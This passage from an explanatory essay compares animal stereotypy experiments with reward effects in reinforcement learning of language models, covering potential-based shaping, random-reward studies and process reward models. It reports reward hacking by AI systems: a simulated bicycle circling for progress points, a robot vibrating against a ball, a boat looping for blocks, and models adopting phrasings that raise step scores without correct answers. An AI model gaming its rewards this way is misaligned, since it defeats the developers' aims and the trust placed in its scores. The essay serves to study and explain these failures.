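A learner may also settle into a fixed routine when reward depends entirely on its actions and comes immediately. Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave 12 pigeons two keys and a square of 25 lights. Pecking one key moved the lit position one place down, and pecking the other moved it one place across. Four pecks on each key, in any order, brought the light from the top left corner to the bottom right and earned food. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. This left 70 different sequences that earned food.

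Each bird nonetheless developed one dominant sequence, which for most birds was four pecks on the left key followed by four on the right, or the reverse. In *Interval And Ratio Reinforcement Of A Complex Sequential Operant In Pigeons* (1982), birds got food either for every fourth correct sequence or for a correct sequence once two minutes had passed. Each bird's dominant sequence made up more than 80% of its sequences, and the schedule made little difference.

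The small model of the turning pigeon also predicts that one sequence will eventually dominate. If luck alone had determined which one, the birds would have been spread across the 70 sequences. But most ended up with one of the two that require only a single move between keys, so they evidently favored convenient sequences.

A fixed order also helped the birds to count. Only 70 of the 256 possible strings of eight pecks contain four of each kind, so a bird that pecked at random would usually fail. By the removal test, then, the routine is not a pure ritual, because the birds probably needed some fixed order, even though a different one would have worked as well.

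When many wordings lead a language model to the right answer, they all earn the same whole-answer reward, as the pigeons' different sequences did, and one may replace the others. In GRPO, once every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the model further toward the wording it uses most. The pigeons, by contrast, kept getting food for their usual sequence.

*Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (Schwartz, 1982) reports seven experiments that gave the task to 115 students, who had to press two keys four times each. They too developed fixed sequences. When the rewards stopped, the students varied their sequences more, as the pigeons had. This increase in variation lets a trainer move from one stage of shaping to the next. Students whom Schwartz told to find the rule behind the rewards did not develop fixed sequences. Students who had first earned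 rewards for successful sequences were later worse at discovering rules, even in problems where the rewards no longer applied.

The last of these findings has not held up well. Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990) added a needed comparison group. In pretraining, they rewarded some students for pressing keys in a particular sequence and rewarded others regardless of what they pressed. The two groups' key presses became equally stereotyped. Both groups then solved as many rule-finding problems as students with no pretraining, and took the same number of trials. Steele and colleagues suggest that repeating a task may be enough to make people's behavior stereotyped, whatever the rewards depend on.

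### Paying for variety

In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, Schwartz (1982) tested whether rewarding pigeons only for varying their actions would prevent fixed routines. The pigeons had to peck each key four times, and a sequence earned food only if it differed from the one before. No bird produced more than a few different sequences or obtained more than half of the available food. Schwartz concluded that the pleasure of a reward makes animals repeat what preceded it, even when they get less food by repeating it.

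Page and Neuringer (1985) found a simpler explanation for why Schwartz's pigeons did not vary their pecks more. They programmed a computer to peck at random under Schwartz's rules, and it earned food on only 29% of trials because it so often made a fifth peck on one key. The pigeons had earned food on 36% of trials, so they had little reason to become more variable.

Schwartz's rule also unintentionally rewarded repetition. It compared each sequence only with the one before, so a bird that alternated its favourite sequence with failed attempts got food every time it repeated the favourite. The birds earned much of their food this way. In language-model terms, the scorer was biased toward the repetition that Schwartz meant to discourage.

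Page and Neuringer dropped the rule requiring four pecks per key but still required each sequence to differ from the last trial's. Their pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. When they restored the four-peck rule, the birds failed as Schwartz's had. Schwartz accepted in 1988 that reward could make pigeons behave almost randomly.

Page and Neuringer used a yoked control to rule out the possibility that the birds varied only because they sometimes went without food. Animals vary more when food stops coming, and a bird under this rule gets no food when it repeats itself. In the usual yoked control, one animal earns rewards and a second receives them at the same moments, whatever it is doing. Both get the same amount of food on the same schedule, so a difference in their behavior should come from the link between action and reward, unless the animals differed to begin with. Page and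 Neuringer avoided that problem by comparing each bird with itself. The computer recorded which trials earned food while the bird was being rewarded for variety, and later replayed that record regardless of what the bird pecked. The birds varied significantly more when the food depended on variety than when they got the same food regardless.

Later work from Neuringer's laboratory tested whether the requirement for earning a reward affects behavior more than how often the reward comes. Four groups of rats had to vary their behavior by different minimum amounts to earn food. They got food every time they met the requirement, then at most about once a minute, and then at most about once every five minutes. The requirement affected how varied their behavior was much more than the frequency of food did. When food came less often, the most varied rats became slightly less varied and the most repetitive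 rats became slightly more varied.

This experiment changed how many sequences earned food, not how finely the reward divided a sequence into parts, so it provides little direct evidence about dense reward. It does suggest that a developer who wants fewer stock phrases should look first at what the scorer rewards. Page and Neuringer's birds also learned to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary their sequences when the keys were red, so discouraging a phrase on one kind of prompt may not discourage it on another.

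### Cats that rubbed against a pole

In 1946 Edwin Guthrie and George Horton published photographs of cats escaping from a glass-fronted puzzle box. A cat opened the door by tilting a pole inside the box, and a camera recorded its posture at that moment. Individual cats often repeated nearly the same movement, such as rubbing a side along the pole. Guthrie believed that an animal tends to repeat the last thing it did in a situation, and the photographs seemed to show movements that had become fixed because escape followed them.

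Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard (1979) noticed that cats also rub against things when they greet people, and that the cats could see Guthrie and Horton watching. When Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box where rubbing the pole opened nothing, the cats still rubbed it, but only when a person was in view. The fixed movement was a greeting to the experimenters and needed no reward. Timberlake and Lucas reached a similar conclusion about the routines of pigeons fed on a timer.

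The photographs could not have revealed this, because they all showed cats that were about to escape. A yoked control, in which a second cat got out whenever the first one did, would have helped. If the second cat had rubbed the pole just as much with people watching, Guthrie and Horton would have had to look for a cause other than escape. A developer can make the same comparison by saving the scores from one training run and giving them, in the same order, to a second copy of the model, whatever it writes. If a phrase becomes equally common in both runs, it would have become common even without a scorer that favoured it.

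## A simulated bicycle rewarded for progress

Animal trainers who use shaping raise the standard as the animal improves, but programmers who borrow the method often keep the same formula for intermediate rewards throughout training. The best-known case of such a formula going wrong is a bicycle simulation from 1998. A theorem published in 1999 shows how to reward progress without the same fault, and researchers now reward language models for progress in a closely related way.

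### Circles that earned a reward

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal at the same time. The program used a version of Sarsa, a method that estimates from experience how much future reward each action leads to. An untrained program that steers almost at random will rarely reach a distant goal, so a reward given only on arrival would teach it little. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the program for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away.

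The bicycle circled its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). They added that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain size is physically very stable.

Suppose, for illustration, that the program earns one point for each metre the bicycle gains on a distant goal and loses none when it moves away. In each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away, so the program earns 40 points. Riding straight to a goal a kilometre away earns 1,000 points, but only once. Circling passes that total on the 26th lap and can keep earning points.

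The story has changed a little in retelling. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a web essay that also collects examples of faulty rewards, describes the bicycle as circling the goal. Circling could not have earned a reward for progress, because a bicycle that stays the same distance from the goal makes no progress toward it.

This is scorer bias rather than chance pairing, because a bicycle that stopped circling and wandered off would have lost its reward. A zigzag or a figure of eight would also have earned reward, so luck or convenience could still have affected which pattern the program settled on. Circles probably had an advantage because they are stable, much as the pigeons with two keys favoured sequences that needed only one switch.

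Other designers have made the same mistake. The web essay recounts how David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and the robot learned to vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. DeepMind (2020) describes a program that earned extra reward in the boat-racing game Coast Runners for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles hitting blocks instead of finishing the race.

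Designers accept the risk because the final reward alone may teach nothing. Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. The arm never learned the task when it was rewarded only for a finished stack. It succeeded when it was also rewarded for reaching and grasping the first brick and for bringing it closer to the second. Some earlier versions of these rewards failed. In one, the arm did not stack the bricks because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In another, it flipped a brick over because the program measured the grasp from the wrong point on the brick.

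### Charging for lost ground

The obvious repair is to take back the reward when the bicycle loses ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly what form the repair must take. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. It might be high near the goal and low far away. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward, the bonus

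$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step the agent has to wait for it. The theorem is that this bonus does not change the best policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one.

The reason becomes clear on adding up the discounted bonuses over a run of T steps, from the starting state s₀ to the final state s_T:

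$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If γ is less than 1, the term for the final state shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. If γ equals 1, that term is zero when the final state has a potential of zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Klassen proves the result differently and points out that, because the shift is the same for all policies, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

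A small example without discounting (γ = 1) shows the difference from the bicycle's reward. An agent moves along a number line from 0 to 2 and back, and the potential of each position is its number.

| Move | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 to 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole loop | +2 | 0 |

Suppose a goal at position 3 gives 10 points and ends the run, which can last at most 100 moves. With the forward-only bonus, going straight to the goal earns 13 points, while looping 24 times first earns 61. With the potential-based bonus, both routes earn 13.

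The γ in the formula matters when the agent discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a plain difference in position would still make the loop worth about 0.36 points, because the two losses come after the gains and count for less. With γ included, the bonuses for the four moves are 0.9, 0.8, −1.1 and −1, and their discounted total is exactly zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any bonus of another form can make the wrong policy best unless the designer knows more about the environment. In Klassen's example, each move loses 1 point and each forward move earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and back then gains 1 point, so the agent should keep moving back and forth. With a bonus of 1.5, the same two moves would lose half a point, and the agent would do better to head for the goal. Forward-only bonuses can therefore be harmless, but the designer has to know how many points a detour loses.

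### What the theorem does not promise

The cancellation can fail at the end of a run. If the designer mistakenly gives a dead end a potential of 20, an agent that finishes there keeps 20 points, more than the 13 it would get for reaching the goal. Counting the potential as zero wherever the run ends fixes this, because the last step then subtracts the potential the agent has accumulated. The dead end earns nothing and the goal earns its original 10. The same rule should apply when a language model's answer reaches a length limit. Otherwise the model could collect credit for a promising solution that it never finishes.

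Even a correct bonus does not penalise pointless behaviour. In the example above, the agent that loops 24 times before going to the goal does exactly as well as the agent that goes straight there, just as it would without the bonus. Discounting or a penalty for each move would break the tie, but the potential cannot. Similarly, if a language model's answers earn the same reward with or without a useless phrase, the theorem guarantees only that they will still tie once the bonus is added.

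The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns, or what it will be doing if training stops early. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate the benefit of a good potential with a pole balanced on a moving cart. If only a crash carries a penalty, all other positions seem equally good until the agent has crashed enough times to learn which positions lead to a crash. A potential that falls as the pole leans makes tipping look bad almost at once. According to the slides, a terrible potential can slow learning and send the agent exploring in the wrong places. The best policy stays the same, but an agent that has spent its training in those places may not have found it.

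Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that whether the agent can use the bonuses to guide its exploration also depends on its starting estimates and the task's own rewards. For example, if the agent initially expects zero from every action, an action that brings a bonus of −1 looks worse than anything it has not tried, and one that brings +1 looks better. When future rewards are discounted, adding a constant to every potential can change these early comparisons, but it does not change the best policy.

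*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary shaping with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that training converged only marginally faster with the potential-based kind. But training was much less sensitive to the size of the potential-based rewards, which is useful because designers usually have to find the right size for a bonus by trial and error.

For language models the same algebra gives a more specific result. Suppose that a training program adds potential-based bonuses to a final reward R, without discounting, and credits each token with everything that comes after it. The state is the text so far. With a potential of zero at the end, the bonuses from any point onward add up to minus the potential of the text at that point, so the next token receives

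$$R - \Phi(\text{text so far})$$

The potential now acts as a baseline, because the amount subtracted is the same whichever token the model writes next, and so it cancels on average. Even if the potential is higher for text containing "let me double-check", the bonus gives the model no lasting incentive to write that phrase. A good potential makes the updates less noisy, which should reduce random drift in how often the model uses filler phrases, while a bad one makes them noisier and could increase that drift.

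This protection is easy to lose. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step score from each step's score before adding them up. Doing the same to potential-based bonuses would make their total depend on the number of steps, so adding an empty step could raise or lower it.

### Progress toward a correct answer

For a written solution, the chance of ending in the right answer can stand in for distance to a goal. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes that chance. The chance is how likely a separate model, the prover, would be to reach the correct answer if it took over at that point.

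Suppose the prover solves a problem 40% of the time from the question alone. The model being trained writes a useful first step, which raises the prover's success rate to 70%. It then writes "Now let's think about this carefully", which leaves the rate at 70%, and then makes an error that lowers it to 20%. Each step's reward is the change in the success rate, so the three steps earn +0.3, 0 and −0.5. If the reward were the success rate itself, the empty sentence would have earned 0.7, and the model could have earned another 0.7 by writing another one.

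*Rewarding Progress* argues that the prover should not simply be the model in training, and extreme cases suggest why. If a model fails from every point, even an excellent step will show no progress. A prover that always succeeds doesn't help either, because it recovers from every error.

*Rewarding Progress* trains verifiers to predict the progress, which avoids running the prover at every step. Search guided by these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than search guided by whole-answer reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Those figures measure how well a finished model chooses among solutions, not what it learns from the rewards. The paper reports that such rewards also improve exploration during reinforcement learning, so the model tries more useful approaches.

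If measured exactly, these rewards are potential-based, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. For a fixed prover, that chance depends only on the question and the text so far. The potential is not always zero at the end of an answer, but it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the leftover term only adds another reward for being correct. The model therefore cannot gain extra reward by making detours and recovering from them.

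A predicted reward may not have this property. If a verifier predicts each change in the chance of success separately, its predictions need not sum to the overall change. It might give +0.2 when the model announces a new plan and −0.1 when the model drops it, even though the real chance of success is back where it started. The model would then gain 0.1 from each abandoned plan and could repeat the cycle for more reward, as in the bicycle example.

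The effect of a scoring error also depends on how the program assigns rewards. Suppose that a stock phrase raises the estimated chance of success by 0.2 for no good reason and the next step brings it back down. If each token's credit includes all later steps, the phrase's credit includes both the gain and the loss, which cancel. If each step keeps only its own score, the phrase gains 0.2 every time and the next step loses 0.2. Including later steps therefore cancels this kind of scorer bias, but it again credits stock phrases for good steps that happen to follow them.

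Separate scores do not eliminate chance either. Suppose the prover's true success rate is 70% both before and after the empty sentence. Estimates based on ten attempts at each point would typically differ by about 20 percentage points by chance. A hundred attempts at each point would reduce the typical difference to about 6 points, but would take ten times as much computation.

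## A mathematics model trained on random rewards

A clock fed Skinner's pigeons whatever they did. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, treated a language model in much the same way, tossing a coin to decide whether each of its answers earned a reward. The model's score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, and researchers still disagree about why. (The lead author is not the Shao who introduced GRPO.)

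A reward set by coin toss does not depend on the text, so it cannot favour one phrase over another. If the model develops a habit anyway, the cause must be chance, the training procedure or something already present in the model before this training.

### Answers marked by coin toss

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer had an even chance of earning a reward of 1 or 0. Other runs based rewards on the correct answers or on various poor substitutes for them. The researchers tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

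| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A successful coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random, instead of half, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, after a period in which accuracy fluctuated. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a rewarded one, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Llama and OLMo2 models, from other developers, gained little from random reward or got worse.

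Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, made up its output (10.816653826391969, which is correct) and then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Under random reward, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%, along with the model's score.

The untrained model was right in 60.9% of its answers with code and 28.0% of those without. If every answer that switched to code became as accurate as the existing code answers, accuracy would rise by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute a similar share of the improvement, 58.3% averaged over the different rewards, to questions on which the model switched from plain language to code.

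This model did better when it wrote code, so the habit was not a ritual, even though nobody had asked for code. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, by 19.4 points, even though that model already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers.

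The starting score of 49.4% may also have been misleadingly low. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with Latin placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%, nearly as much as it reached after training on coin tosses. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers understated what their models could do before training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a question begins and ends. The template lowers the untrained model's accuracy, and much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to it. In the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues caution that large gains from random reward need not reflect better reasoning.

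### Why a coin toss still moves the model

When the advantage is independent of the text, the average push in the policy gradient is the product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \mathbb{E}[A] \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = 0$$

Both averages are zero because GRPO's advantages cancel within each group and the gradients cancel on average over the tokens the model might write. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) make the same point by noting that every policy earns the same average reward from a coin toss, so no change to the model raises that average.

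An individual update is rarely zero, however. Take a phrase that appears in an answer with probability p, and let z be its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The reward r is +1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, and the learning rate η sets the size of the updates. If z is the only thing training can change, one sample changes it by

$$\Delta z = \begin{cases} \eta \, r \, (1-p) & \text{if the phrase appears} \\ -\eta \, r \, p & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

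With p = 0.5 and η = 0.1, each sample moves the log-odds by 0.05, up or down with equal probability. The moves average zero but seldom cancel exactly. After n samples, their total has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √n, which is 1 after 400 samples. Log-odds of +1 correspond to a probability of about 73%, and −1 to about 27%. Roughly two training runs in three would end with the phrase's probability between 27% and 73%, and the rest would end outside that range.

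Suppose a phrase has a real effect on reward, so that answers containing it earn 0.1 more on average. The average push is then η × p(1−p) × 0.1, or 0.0025 per sample, which also adds up to 1 after 400 samples. Chance drift is usually larger than the real effect before that point and smaller later, because the real effect grows in proportion to n and chance drift only in proportion to √n.

The steps shrink as the phrase becomes very common or very rare. At 99% a typical step is a fifth of its size at 50%, so a phrase that has drifted that far can stay there for a long time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that when a model chooses between two options under random reward, the average update makes the choice more lopsided while both options have a probability between 17.6% and 82.4%. Outside that range, it makes the choice more even. Chance alone can therefore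 give a model a strong preference, but it doesn't usually push that preference to certainty. The pigeons in the earlier small model had no such limit, because food always strengthened what they were doing, whereas a lost coin toss weakens what the language model did.

### Larger batches and more scores

Training programs average the pushes from many answers before changing the model, which reduces the drift. With 16 answers in each update, the random part of an update is four times smaller. After 400 updates of this size, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.25 instead of 1, and the phrase typically ends between 44% and 56%. A real effect on reward would still have moved it by the full 1. If the developer spreads the original 400 answers over 25 updates of 16, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06, but the real effect shrinks by the same factor of 16. Raising the learning rate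 sixteenfold to make up for the smaller number of updates brings back all of the original drift. (The optimisers used in practice rescale each update, so the exact numbers would differ.)

Giving each token its own score does not by itself add to the drift. Suppose an answer has two places where the phrase could appear, with a probability of 0.5 at each. If one coin toss decides the reward for the whole answer, the two pushes add up to 0.1 when the model makes the same choice in both places and cancel when it makes different choices, and these outcomes are equally likely. If each place has its own coin toss, the pushes are still equally likely to add up or cancel. In both cases, the log-odds move by 0.1 half the time and otherwise stay put. The standard deviation is also the same for longer answers, provided that the individual scores are no noisier than the whole-answer score.

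The drift grows when each token's credit includes all the later scores, as in the step-by-step version of *DeepSeekMath*. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of four scores has twice the standard deviation of one. The phrase needs only 100 samples to drift as far as it did in 400, and with 100 scores it would need only four samples. Credit for the first words of an answer includes the most scores, so stock openings should drift more than stock endings. Dividing the total by the number of scores would reduce the noise, but it would reduce the credit for any single good step even more.

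The coin-toss experiments all gave one reward for each whole answer, so they do not test this prediction. The nearest evidence is on errors in otherwise correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, including one that compared errors shared by a whole group of answers with errors on individual answers. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The finer-grained errors did more harm in that study, although it measured accuracy and not phrasing.

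Scoring errors that depend on the text do far more damage than errors independent of it. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the scorer wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate scorer. When the word was "Certainly", used as an opening, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. This scorer bias pushes every update in the same direction, so larger batches don't average it out.

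### Whether clipping favours old habits

Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO itself was pushing the model in a consistent direction even though the rewards were random. In their runs, the model wrote 1,024 answers at a time, and the program used them for eight updates of 128 answers each. By the later updates, the model had changed slightly since writing the answers. GRPO therefore uses a safeguard called clipping, which ignores further pushes in the same direction once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20% of its original value.

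These limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore block some updates that lower its probability but none that raise it, so on balance the probability rises. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at only 0.024. Clipping should thus make a model favor what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included code, even when the reward carries no information.

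The first experiments seemed to support this. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens, its use of code and its accuracy all rose. Without clipping, the token probabilities hardly changed and accuracy did not reliably improve. Shao and colleagues called the idea a conjecture in 2025, but presented it as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Their comparison is weaker than it looks. They removed clipping in three ways. When they simply switched it off, the results varied widely, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The other two methods used each batch of answers for a single update, so the clipping limits never applied. Those runs were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates. In one of them, each update averaged all 1,024 answers, which by the arithmetic above should cut the chance drift to an eighth as well. The model may have changed little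 in these runs because it had less opportunity to change.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly identical settings, except that their prompt asked the model to put its final answer in a box. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Without clipping, accuracy often rose and the model's choice of words became more varied. With clipping, accuracy sometimes fell and the choice of words became less varied. Accuracy could therefore rise while the model was becoming less tied to its habits. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger model went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before its updates grew out of control and its score collapsed.

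They also calculated that the unclipped part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This is less decisive, because it compares only their sizes, not their directions. The unclipped part points in a different direction each time, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the correction always pointed in the same direction, its total would be as large after about 300 updates (17 squared).

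Oertell and colleagues reported that accuracy stays flat under random reward when the training method follows the true policy gradient, which would mean the gains are a side effect of GRPO's shortcuts. But Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell's team used a learning rate five times smaller and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens. The smaller learning rate alone would reduce chance drift fivefold, so we would expect flat scores even if drift caused the gains elsewhere.

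Random reward can therefore raise a model's score without clipping. Clipping may still explain why code became more common in Shao and colleagues' runs, since both teams found that it makes a model's output less varied.

### Test questions the model had seen before

Much of MATH-500 was probably in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining data. When Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, it completed none of the problem statements.

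Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on them, while random rewards made training unstable and led to no reliable gain. They conclude that random reward only helps the model recall answers it has memorised. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On a 2025 competition, which was written after the model's training data was collected, the gains from rewards other than the one for correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Random reward had gained about 10 points on the 2024 competition. But each competition has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

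Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They used versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards, and tracked the one that had learned from wrong answers. As its training went on, it assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems, but lower probability to the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues traced the recall to particular layers of the Qwen model, and could raise or lower its scores on the questions it had seen by strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers.

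Memorisation is compatible with the growth of code reasoning. Shao and colleagues found that the model still used code and answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold the same problems as different stories. They suspect that its training data included many solutions written in code.

Recall cannot explain every gain, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies saved at many points during pretraining. The test used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model had no stored answers to them. One copy scored 13.5% before training on random rewards and gained 26.8 points on average from it. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

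### What a stronger model has to gain

Chen and colleagues propose a third explanation, that random reward helps models that are already good at the task. Such a model writes few wrong answers, so random reward reinforces few of them. In support they cite the Llama model that learned from a stronger one. It also improved with clipping on, while the smaller, weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved little. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving. The Llama result does not rule out memorisation, because they found that the model's base and teacher had also been exposed to MATH-500.

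Their mathematics explains why a strong model trains steadily on random rewards better than it explains why the model improves. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct answers would together score 4 points above the group average. With coin tosses, that advantage falls to zero on average. If 14 answers are correct, it falls from 1.75 points to zero. A strong model therefore loses less, and its updates fluctuate less, but correct answers gain nothing on average in either case.

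Mao and colleagues tested this account by training two copies of OLMo-2 on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. One copy came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had then been trained briefly on selected, higher-quality text. When both learned from answers written by the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When both learned from the earlier copy's answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both copies, so the difference must lie in the models themselves. The later copy was not strong by ordinary standards, since it began with 13.5% correct.

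In another experiment, they replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in some runs. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither case gave the model problems to solve, so the successful runs must have changed how it answers this kind of request in general. The model seems to have already been disposed to the behaviour that emerged, as Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons were to the pecking they shared.

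Chance drift could then produce an average gain without favouring good answers. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points, but it can gain more than 80. If it has a much better way of working that it seldom uses, some runs will drift into it, and their gains will outweigh the losses in the others. The scatter in Mao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Across 12 copies of OLMo-2 from the later stage of training, the average effect of random reward ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average.

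Drift explains the original Qwen result less well, because Shao and colleagues' runs with clipping improved consistently across random seeds. Likewise, if a phrase that doesn't affect answer quality became more common in nearly every run under random reward, clipping or an initial bias in the model would be a likelier cause than drift.

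## Mathematics solutions scored step by step

Process reward models, which score each written step of a solution, can favour some phrases over others, unlike a coin toss. Developers have had good results using them to pick the best of many finished solutions. But a language model trained on the same scores often learns ways of writing that raise the scores without producing more correct answers. Most of these habits earn their reward reliably, so they are reward hacking rather than superstition in Skinner's sense.

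### How a model learns to mark steps

Someone first has to judge which steps are right. PRM800K, the most widely used collection of such judgements, took 800,000 human labels to cover just 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, *ScalePRM*, 2025). In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues used these labels to turn Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from the coin-toss experiments, into a scorer. They replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. When the scorer chose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in a standard test, it picked a correct one 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer and 42.4% for generating a single solution.

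Rahman and colleagues used a larger model instead of people to check every solution 16 times, and kept the majority verdict on each step. These verdicts agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Scorers trained on the majority verdicts did slightly better than scorers trained on labels from a checker that knew the correct final answer. That checker tended to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and to fail sound steps when the final answer was wrong.

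A developer has to turn the marks into rewards before training on them, and the choice of scale can create a habit by itself. Suppose the scorer gives every step a 90% chance of being correct. If the reward is the sum of those chances, a five-step solution earns 4.5 and the same solution split into ten steps earns 9, which favours padding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses the logarithm of the chance instead. Each step then lowers the total by about 0.11, so the five-step version loses 0.53 and the ten-step version loses 1.05, which favours brevity.

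### Plans that never reached an answer

Cheng and colleagues' scorer gave good steps positive marks and bad steps negative ones. The usual method, as in *DeepSeekMath*, credits each step with its own mark plus all later marks. The table shows these credits for a solution from Cheng and colleagues' training runs, before the program subtracts a baseline. The model only plans in the first three steps and tries to solve the problem in the other six. The last column shows the credit under the worst-step rule, which they proposed as a remedy.

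| Step | Mark | Credit when marks are summed | Credit under the worst-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

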